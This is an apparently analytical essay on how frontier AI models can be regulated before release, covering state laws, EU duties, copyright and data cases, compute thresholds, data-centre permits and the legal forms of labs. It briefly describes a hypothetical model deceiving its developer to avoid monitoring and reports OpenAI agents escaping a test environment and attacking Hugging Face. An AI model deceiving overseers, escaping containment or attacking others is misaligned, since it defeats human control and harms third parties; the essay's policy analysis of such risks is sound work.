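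SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, a much narrower rule than the Commission's. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, which matters most for models that nobody outside the company has seen.

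California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. This makes the labs' voluntary promises enforceable, although each lab still decides what to promise. According to a California Assembly analysis, the maximum was originally $10 million, and amendments removed the internal-use assessments from the public disclosures.

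New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text, copies most of California's definitions and duties but applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Developers have 72 hours to report most critical incidents, rather than California's 15 days. As in California, they submit internal-use summaries every three months, but the state must agree to any other schedule. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

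In New York, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company, its contacts and its main owners. A private company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one must list only holders of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement at least every two years. Once it has filed the statement and paid its share of the office's costs, it can start training without waiting for a decision. The rule gives the state a register of large developers but no information about the training runs they plan.

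Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It too applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The bill summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says they must publish a framework that addresses "risks from internal use of frontier models". The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) adds that they must send regular internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger.

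Illinois was the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's maximum penalties match New York's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits and some other duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), by the software distributor Carahsoft, lists the framework and the quarterly summaries among the later duties.

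### The gap over internal use

Rules modelled on product law apply when a company supplies a finished product to someone else. If only the lab uses a model, the lab never supplies it to anyone, and there may be no specific day when the model is finished. Engineers try the model on a few tasks, give it access to more tools and gradually come to depend on it. The same work can be both research on the model and ordinary use of it.

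Internal use can also be riskier than sale. Kwon and Casper point out that employees often work with versions with fewer safeguards, and that a lab may let an internal model run code, change software or start training runs. The models customers use seldom have such access to the lab's own systems. Models already write most of the new code at Anthropic, so an undetected fault in one of them could affect the models that come after it.

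California and New York tried to deal with this directly, but neither defined "extensively". A lab could measure extensive use by the number of employees using the model, the hours they use it or the tasks they entrust to it, and each measure could give a different answer. Legislators could fix this part of the problem with a clearer trigger, such as the first time a model is allowed to change production code without a person's approval.

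Timing is harder to fix. A lab might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on internal code and connecting it to other tools. By March the model's abilities may have changed considerably, but if the lab judges each change too small to matter, it need not report again until the next quarterly summary. The European Code instead ties reassessment to changes in the model, but it also lets the provider decide whether a change is material.

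Regulators also lack the customer complaints, independent tests and news reports that a released product generates, because customers, researchers and journalists can't see an internal model. The states receive summaries rather than the underlying test results, and New York's register lists developers but not their models. Illinois's audits, adopted after Kwon and Casper wrote, should help because an auditor may be able to check whether a lab carried out the assessments it summarised. An annual audit will still miss much of what happens between visits.

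A broad definition of internal use could subject ordinary experiments to regulation, and detailed reports would contain trade secrets that thieves and competitors want. Kwon and Casper accept both concerns but note that nuclear inspectors work on site and that drug companies submit trial protocols before testing. Confidentiality has not prevented early oversight in those industries. However, regulators there usually know which plant or trial they are supervising, while an AI regulator would first have to find out that the model exists.

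### Laws on training data

Data-protection law applies from the moment a company collects or uses personal data, whether or not it ever releases a model. In June 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its privacy policy in Brazil so that it could train generative AI on users' public posts. On 2 July Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta to suspend this use, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. The authority objected that Meta had not shown an adequate legal basis, informed users poorly, made it difficult to opt out and failed to protect children's data. It lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out and exclude minors' data for the time being.

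The fine would have come to only about $530,000 over those 59 days, which is negligible for Meta. The order worked anyway, probably because Meta had a large Brazilian business to protect and could comply without giving up its models. The authority also learned of the new policy in time to act, because Meta had to announce it to users. Brazil, which has no leading lab, thus changed what a foreign lab could put into its models. The order did not control the models' size or capabilities, and Meta could still train them on data from elsewhere. Meta had already postponed similar training on European users' posts in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, and it resumed only the following year.

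Copyright gives private owners similar control over training data, though usually only after a lab has used it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to build its models. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, and that Anthropic could also scan print copies it had bought. But he held that the exception did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded for a permanent library.

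Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each, and to destroy the pirated files. The payment was about seven times the computing cost of the hypothetical run. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 for each wilful infringement, the claims would have come to $72 billion. A jury might well have awarded much less, but a risk of that size gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle.

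The settlement came years after the first downloads and did not require Anthropic to delete any model. It still affects future design considerably, because labs now have a reason to buy or license books before training. The ruling left them free to train on books they had acquired lawfully. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed that part of the ruling, and other judges may disagree with it.

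The EU AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content used to train their models. The policy must cover works whose owners have reserved them against data mining. The European Commission expects providers to apply the policy throughout a model's life, but does not require them to retrain models that were on the market before August 2025 if doing so would be impossible or disproportionately burdensome.

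Some regulators can order a company to destroy a model built on data it had no right to use. American lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, used it in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the facial-recognition models it had developed with them. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial-recognition system, along with algorithms developed from them.

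European authorities have a comparable remedy. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that they could order a company to erase a model it had developed with unlawfully processed personal data, if erasure was proportionate and less severe measures would not work.

Deletion is a much heavier sanction than the fines in the state laws. A lab that lost the hypothetical model would have to spend at least another $210 million on computing and repeat the post-training, and it might fall months behind its competitors. Since engineers cannot reliably remove particular data from a trained model, it is safest to check the data before training. But the FTC's orders concerned small, specialised systems. When a model is trained on trillions of tokens, the unlawful data may be a tiny share, and a court might hesitate to order the whole model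 deleted. Deletion also achieves little once a lab has published the weights.

### An example: six months of internal use

Suppose a lab has $70 billion of annual revenue, research offices in San Francisco and New York, and customers in Europe and Illinois. It has sold frontier models for years and has signed the European Code. On 7 December 2026 its managers approve the same 35-day run for a model they hope to sell in Europe eventually. Training starts on 4 January 2027 and ends on 8 February. Staff then use the model for coding and research until 8 August, without giving any outsider access. On 3 May they discover that the model has been deceiving them to avoid monitoring. The deception is serious enough to count as a critical safety incident but puts no one in imminent danger. The lab submits its state summaries by calendar quarter.

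| Law | What the lab has to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Establish a legal basis for using personal data and inform the people concerned | Before it uses the data |
| Copyright | Obtain works lawfully | Before it copies them |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission of the planned compute | 21 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model and hardware | Continuously from 4 January 2027 |
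| EU AI Act | Submit the Code's detailed model report | Not due before release |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers internal use | Already due for its earlier models |
| SB 53 | Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments | 31 March and 30 June 2027 |
| SB 53 | Report the incident | 18 May 2027 |
| RAISE Act | File a disclosure statement | Before New York staff work on the model |
| RAISE Act | Publish a framework and send internal-use summaries | Framework from 1 January 2027; summaries on 31 March and 30 June |
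| RAISE Act | Report the incident | 6 May 2027 |
| SB 315 | Report the incident | 6 May 2027 |
| SB 315 | Publish a framework, send summaries and undergo an audit | From 2028, on Carahsoft's dates |

The Commission would hear about the run two weeks before it started, in time to ask questions. If the lab never intended to sell the model in Europe and used it only for research, the lab could argue that it had no obligations to the Commission. The states would receive their first summaries seven weeks after training ended. They would learn of the deception in May, but could not use these laws to make the lab stop using the model.

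If the lab sent neither state its two summaries, it would risk fines of up to $2 million in California and $4 million in New York, less than 3% of the computing cost of the run. Those fines may still be enough to make the lab comply, because a summary costs very little to write and a public violation would embarrass the lab. They would be far too small to enforce a duty to postpone training or stop using a valuable model.

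## How a regulator can detect a large training run

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to determine when a rule applies. A lab can work out this compute in advance from the planned size of the model and its data, whereas nobody can reliably judge a model's dangers before it exists, as the dispute over SB 1047 showed.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give other reasons for using compute. It is inexpensive to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the lab's secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies. A lab that cuts its compute to avoid the law will usually get a weaker model. But they recommend using compute only as a first filter to choose which models to test, and then basing each model's safeguards on the test results.

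### Working out the compute of a run

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is far behind current models, but it is a good check on the approximation C ≈ 6ND because Meta published the figures. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives N as 405 billion parameters and D as 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total. It is nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ and less than half the American one of 10²⁶.

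Meta knew this total before the main run began, because the Llama Team started from a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The team trained small models, none with more than 10²² FLOP, to find the best design for that budget. The results suggested a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what the team chose. The team also forecast the large model's score on a benchmark of science questions and underestimated it only slightly. Forecasting whether a model could help someone build a weapon is much harder, but a lab that plans this way can easily tell a regulator how large a run will be.

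For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N usually includes only these active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. This is below both thresholds and is a twentieth of the compute in the hypothetical 35-day run, which had the same total number of parameters and the same amount of data.

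### How little warning there may be

The Llama Team used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and each performed about 400 trillion useful operations per second, or 41% of its maximum. At that rate the run would have taken about 67 days without interruptions.

Larger clusters shorten this considerably. Suppose a lab has 100,000 H100s and achieves 40% of their maximum, which is roughly 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip:

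100,000 × 0.40 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

The hypothetical run uses chips of about this speed, so it would cross the American threshold six days before it finished. If the lab had 500,000 chips and used them equally well, it would reach 10²⁶ in less than six days. A regulator can do very little about a run that it first hears of when the run crosses the threshold. Useful warning has to come from the lab's plans or from the preparations a run requires.

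### What training compute misses

Governments set compute thresholds on the assumption that more pre-training makes a model more capable. This was reasonable at the time, but labs have since found other ways to improve their models.

Reinforcement learning is one reason a model's total training compute may mislead a regulator about its capability. Heim and Koessler put the compute for fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training in most cases, with a maximum of about 14% among large models, and advised regulators not to count it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites estimates that post-training had grown to between 10% and 20% of all training compute. A regulator can include post-training in the total, but a computing operation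 spent on reinforcement learning may still add more capability than one spent on pre-training.

A model like o1 also performs better when given more computing power for each question, so two companies could get quite different results from identical copies with the same training compute. A company can also run dozens of small models together on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, which was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ threshold, could outperform many larger models in mathematics and coding.

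In distillation, a lab trains one model on the outputs of another. Whether the trained model crosses a legal compute threshold can depend on whether the law counts the compute used to generate those outputs. Suppose the hypothetical model, with 1 trillion parameters, generates 5 trillion tokens of training data for a student model with 100 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the European threshold. Generating the data takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or another 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings the total above the threshold. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate such data.

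More efficient algorithms let a lab reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. Heim and Koessler expect this change to be gradual, and they note that the threshold may also need to rise because smaller companies start to cross it as computing gets cheaper. When they wrote, the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, training compute would grow from Llama 3.1's total to 10²⁶ operations in about eight months. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), no known model had passed 10²⁶ by early 2025, but a threshold that no developer has reached can cover every large one within a few years.

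Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a legal definition would have to settle, such as whether to count failed runs that a lab restarts from an earlier point. These questions can be answered, but if each American state answers them differently, one state's law may cover a model that a nearly identical law in another state leaves out, and labs will have a reason to design models that stay just under the threshold.

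Caputo wrote *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* in early 2025, when several leading labs were reportedly disappointed with their largest pre-training runs and some researchers blamed a shortage of good training data. He argued that if pre-training stopped producing better models, other companies would catch up with the leaders and chips might become cheap. Regulators could then no longer predict where the next advance would come from, or limit their attention to a few large companies. He presented this as a possibility, and also described a "return to scale" in which labs would spend their compute on reasoning and synthetic data instead.

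So far, events have been closer to the return to scale. By mid-2025 Google, DeepSeek and most other frontier developers had adopted the reasoning approach, but chips did not become plentiful. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in leaked remarks from July 2026 that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of compute commitments also suggest that scale still matters.

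Caputo was right that pre-training compute would become a worse guide to what a particular model can do, but total compute is still a good guide to which companies are at the frontier. Labs do not usually publish how they divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell how much less accurate the thresholds have become.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

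Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies according to their spending, which would avoid most of these problems. The sample legal text in their paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Supporters of regulating AI labs as institutions compare them with banks, which American law regulates largely in this way because financial products change quickly and a failure in one part of a bank can spread to the rest. Legislators can also keep track of a handful of large companies more easily than they can keep track of training methods. Some risks are not tied to any single model, since a lab might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from thieves, for example, or employ someone who sabotages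 its security systems.

A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and separately whenever it made a major decision likely to produce a large gain in capability. A regulator could treat the start of a large training run as such a decision. The law would then not need to define what counts as a new model.

One objection is that a lab could divide its spending among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies develop frontier AI.

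They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less, though they argue that the largest developers would still need special rules. Even now, the sample threshold of $1 billion leaves a considerable gap. A company could pay for three runs like the hypothetical one, at about $210 million of computing each, and still have $370 million left for other research before reaching it. Legislators could close this gap by covering any company that either spends $1 billion or trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but they would then have to define training compute after all.

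A spending trigger would cover the new labs that California's revenue test misses, because they have research budgets before they have revenue. But it wouldn't show when a lab was training a model, so a regulator would still depend on the lab's reports. Two members of Congress introduced a bill in July 2026, the Frontier Act, that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer. The secretary would find it hard to use that power on a training run nobody had reported.

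### Signs outside the lab

A regulator can check a lab's reports against chip sales, because few companies make advanced chips and a cluster of 100,000 is a very large order. But the buyer may be a cloud company or a financing company rather than the lab, as in Anthropic's Broadcom deal, and chips can move after the sale. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it had either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require the location of advanced chips to be verified.

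Export controls can also stop a project. Liang could not make up for a shortage of American chips with Chinese ones, which suggests that the controls work to some extent. Kimi K3 is a sign that they also have gaps. Transformer argues for tighter controls and regards rented chips as perhaps the largest gap.

Customer checks by cloud providers would address that gap. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and report those who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule when Biden left office. A newer bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would bar Chinese companies from American cloud computing, but neither proposal covers American labs.

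A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at the speed assumed above, and a provider would certainly notice a customer that used so many. But the provider's records may not show whether the customer trained a model or answered users' questions. Caputo points out that, to tell the difference, providers would have to learn something about what their customers were doing, and that this would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs. A lab can also divide some work, such as generating synthetic data, among several providers. If the lab owns its data centres, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3.1, the regulator has no outside provider to ask.

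A cloud provider can cut off a customer during a training run. A law requiring the provider to do this when a regulator orders it would be the fastest way to stop training on rented chips, and would not depend on the lab's cooperation.

A regulator can detect a large site much earlier from its demand for electricity. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. The developer of a new site usually has to arrange this power, and get permission to build, long before the chips arrive.

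| Sign | When it appears | What a regulator can learn | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own notice | Before the run, if the law requires it | Planned compute | None without a separate legal power |
| Chip sales | Usually months before | Buyer and quantity, but not always the final user | Export controls, for foreign buyers |
| Cloud customer checks | When the customer reserves or uses chips | Customer and chip-hours | Strong, if the law obliges providers to refuse service |
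| Grid connection | Often a year or more before | Site, power demand and sometimes owner | Strong for new sites that need the grid |
| Building and environmental permits | Often a year or more before | Site, generators and water use | Strong for new sites |

### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre waiting for a grid connection. ERCOT postponed its first group study of large power users the same day. It also stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would exceed that threshold with cooling included.

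Governor Greg Abbott's audit of the Texas data center interconnection queue required developers to disclose much of what an AI regulator would want to know, including each project's financing, owners, "controlling interests", and power and water use (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). Projects that refused risked losing access to the grid (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026).

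The threat of losing a grid connection seems to have made companies more willing to answer questions. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that the utility commission had earlier asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 had replied. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that by November ERCOT had answers from 93% of the 465 projects it asked. The two groups are not the same, but the difference in response rates is too large to ignore.

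The list of projects is still a poor way to find a training run. In August it held more than 1,800 requests for 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the utility commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it conditionally placed 204 projects in its top tier and excluded 373 from the first study. The top-tier projects averaged about 325 megawatts, enough for several clusters of the size described here. A regulator also cannot tell from a request for power whether the site will train models or serve customers.

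Jacobs notes that the pause also did not cover areas outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso, or data centres that generated their own power. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). This could reach sites with their own gas turbines, which need air-pollution permits. In October campaigners found that the agency was still approving some construction permits. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

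The permit halt lasted eight weeks. The agency resumed issuing permits by 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings, and one of the first reported approvals went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027 and promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until the legislature passed stricter laws.

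Other places have taken similar steps. New York began a year-long halt in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Jacobs describes it as broader than the Texas halt. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, a major centre of the industry, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

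The aims were local, at least in Texas. Abbott, who had called the state the country's AI epicentre less than a year earlier, cited affordable energy, a reliable grid and water for communities. The audit did not cover the models that the data centres would train. The pause applied equally to data centres for frontier training and those for storing company records, and it left existing sites running. A lab with enough chips already installed in Texas could have started and finished the 35-day run during the pause.

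A long moratorium in several large states might slow the growth of total compute, and people who want more time for safety research might welcome that. But each state's delay would end when it had solved its power and water problems, whether or not anyone understood the models better. Developers could also build elsewhere. Unless legislators changed the law, a utility commission would probably exceed its powers if it refused a connection because it feared a future model.

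The ownership records may be more useful for AI safety than the pause. If Texas shared them, an AI regulator could learn which company would control a large new cluster and ask that company about its plans well before the first training run.

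## Founding an AI lab and choosing its legal form

Founders need nobody's approval to start an AI lab. In the United States, they usually file a short certificate in Delaware that gives the company's name, an address for legal papers and the number of shares it may issue. They don't have to name the owners, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a separate federal duty to report them. In the United Kingdom, founders register with Companies House and new directors must prove their identity, but a private company needs no minimum capital. EU countries set their own rules. Germany requires €25,000 of capital for its standard private company, while France requires €1.

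None of these places requires an AI-specific licence to found a lab. New York's disclosure statement comes closest, but the law's revenue test excludes new labs.

Founders can raise $1 billion or more before releasing a product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Three months later, with about ten employees, it raised $1 billion. It had announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then, so rules that apply at release might not affect it for years. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 and raised $2 billion that July, about three months before it released a product.

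The Information reported that Murati's deal effectively gave her a veto over her board on decisions such as selling the company or firing executives. Lawyers told the publication that this much control was unprecedented. Murati and her investors agreed on these terms privately, and no public body had to consider whether one person should hold that power over a lab.

### How founding a bank differs

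A new bank in the United States needs a charter from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency for national banks. In practice, it also needs deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The agencies check the applicants' business plan and the personal histories of the proposed directors and managers. The FDIC normally expects a new bank to keep core capital of at least 8% of its assets for its first three years. Examiners supervise the bank from the day it opens, and anyone who later wants to buy control must notify a regulator first.

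Checks on owners and managers would carry over to labs most easily. A lab's managers control model weights that criminals and foreign governments may want to steal, so a regulator could reasonably ask who they are and who pays them. Supervising a lab from its first day would also help, because the supervisor would already know the lab when it trained a large model. Britain lets some new banks open under restrictions, typically with no more than £50,000 of deposits in total, while they finish building their systems. A lab could similarly start with limited compute and get more once inspectors had checked its security.

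Minimum capital rules depend much more on risks specific to banking. A bank's capital absorbs losses on bad loans before depositors lose money, and deposit insurance discourages bank runs. A lab has no depositors, and most of the people a dangerous model might hurt have no dealings with the lab. Safe Superintelligence's billion dollars did not make its research safer. Compulsory liability insurance, which American nuclear plants already have to carry, would suit a lab's risks better, but insurers would struggle to price the risk of an AI catastrophe because none has ever happened.

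Deciding which founders would need a licence is also hard. A bank can be identified by the deposits it takes, but in June 2024 Safe Superintelligence looked much like any other software start-up. A rule that applied at a company's first funding round above $500 million would have covered both Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines without affecting thousands of smaller companies.

A drawback of strict entry rules is that they protect companies already in the market. American regulators approved more than 100 new banks in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis and only a handful a year for much of the following decade, although low interest rates were partly responsible for the drop. An equally demanding licence for AI labs might leave frontier AI to today's leading companies.

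### Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's operating company. A PBC is a Delaware legal form for companies that pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

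Delaware law does not specify how much weight directors of a public benefit corporation must give each of the interests they balance. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and choose something that at least some people of sound judgment would approve. If Anthropic's board postponed a model for six months as a precaution, a shareholder who lost money would have little chance of winning in court. The same protection would cover a board that released the model early to beat a competitor.

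Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, 2% would have cost about $19 billion. The company listed in November, so about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83 would now be enough. A pension fund could easily afford that, but it would still have to show that the directors' decision was uninformed, self-interested or irrational.

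Regulators have almost no role in this process. State officials check that the founding papers are in order, and the company must report on its public purpose every two years, but only to its shareholders. Shareholders with a majority of the voting shares can end the company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Elon Musk's xAI, which began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped that status by May 2024.

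Anthropic added a private restraint, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect some of the company's directors, and over time a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors after consulting the company. Through the board, they can influence who runs the lab before a model exists, which no regulator can do.

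However, the trust's power depends on the shareholders. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If the 50.1% of votes that the founders share counts in that decision, it would be enough to block a change and would supply much of the majority needed to pass one. Only the company and large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust's terms. If the trustees neglected their task, a public official would probably have no way to make them act.

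### Charity law and OpenAI's recapitalisation

OpenAI is the only leading lab whose legal form in practice needed public officials' consent. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and it later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In 2024 it planned to convert into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's recapitalization on 9 October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on a state law on the supervision of charities. The law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, according to the California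 Department of Justice's agreement with OpenAI, *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions", but by then the company had already agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, after talks with both attorneys general. They continued to use the review to press for more. In September they met OpenAI and wrote to its board about reports linking chatbots to suicides, reminding the directors that the plan was "subject to review" and urging them to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*

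OpenAI had good reason to compromise with the attorneys general. The Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025, so even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won might have been very expensive. The attorneys general had legal authority, more than a year's notice and a lab within their jurisdiction, and they could penalize OpenAI by delaying the restructuring.

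California signed its agreement on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced a day later that it would not object. The main conditions were:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. It holds only about 26% of the company, going by the other holdings listed in University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
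- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives its papers.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a move of the headquarters out of the state.

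The second condition is considerably stricter than the ordinary duty of a PBC's directors, who must always weigh the shareholders' interests.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

California can sue OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court if it breaks the agreement. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet Attorney General Rob Bonta's office every quarter, and the office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review any transaction that requires notice. But the agreement sets no penalty for a breach, and although the 21-day notice period gives California time to object or sue, the state cannot veto a transaction.

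Neither attorney general gained the power to stop a training run. California's agreement gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, including in model development. That right might cover training, but it would matter only if the committee used it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen calling the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but pressure from staff and investors brought him back within five days, which lends some support to Weissman's point.

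In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The committee had been responsible for overseeing safety in development for the previous nine months. The attack suggests that rules about who makes decisions are a poor substitute for rules about how to contain a model. The conditions may still have had some value, since a board that answered only to investors might have been even less careful.

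Both attorneys general have since subpoenaed OpenAI. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served his subpoena about a month later, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Baker (2026) reports Delaware's subpoena in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

On 16 November California sued the foundation and the PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information". If that is true, the quarterly meetings have not given California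 the information it needs. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that it was being open about the problem and that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community, rather than on charity law. Bonta probably found it easier to argue that the testing was dangerous than that the nonprofit's directors had betrayed their mission.

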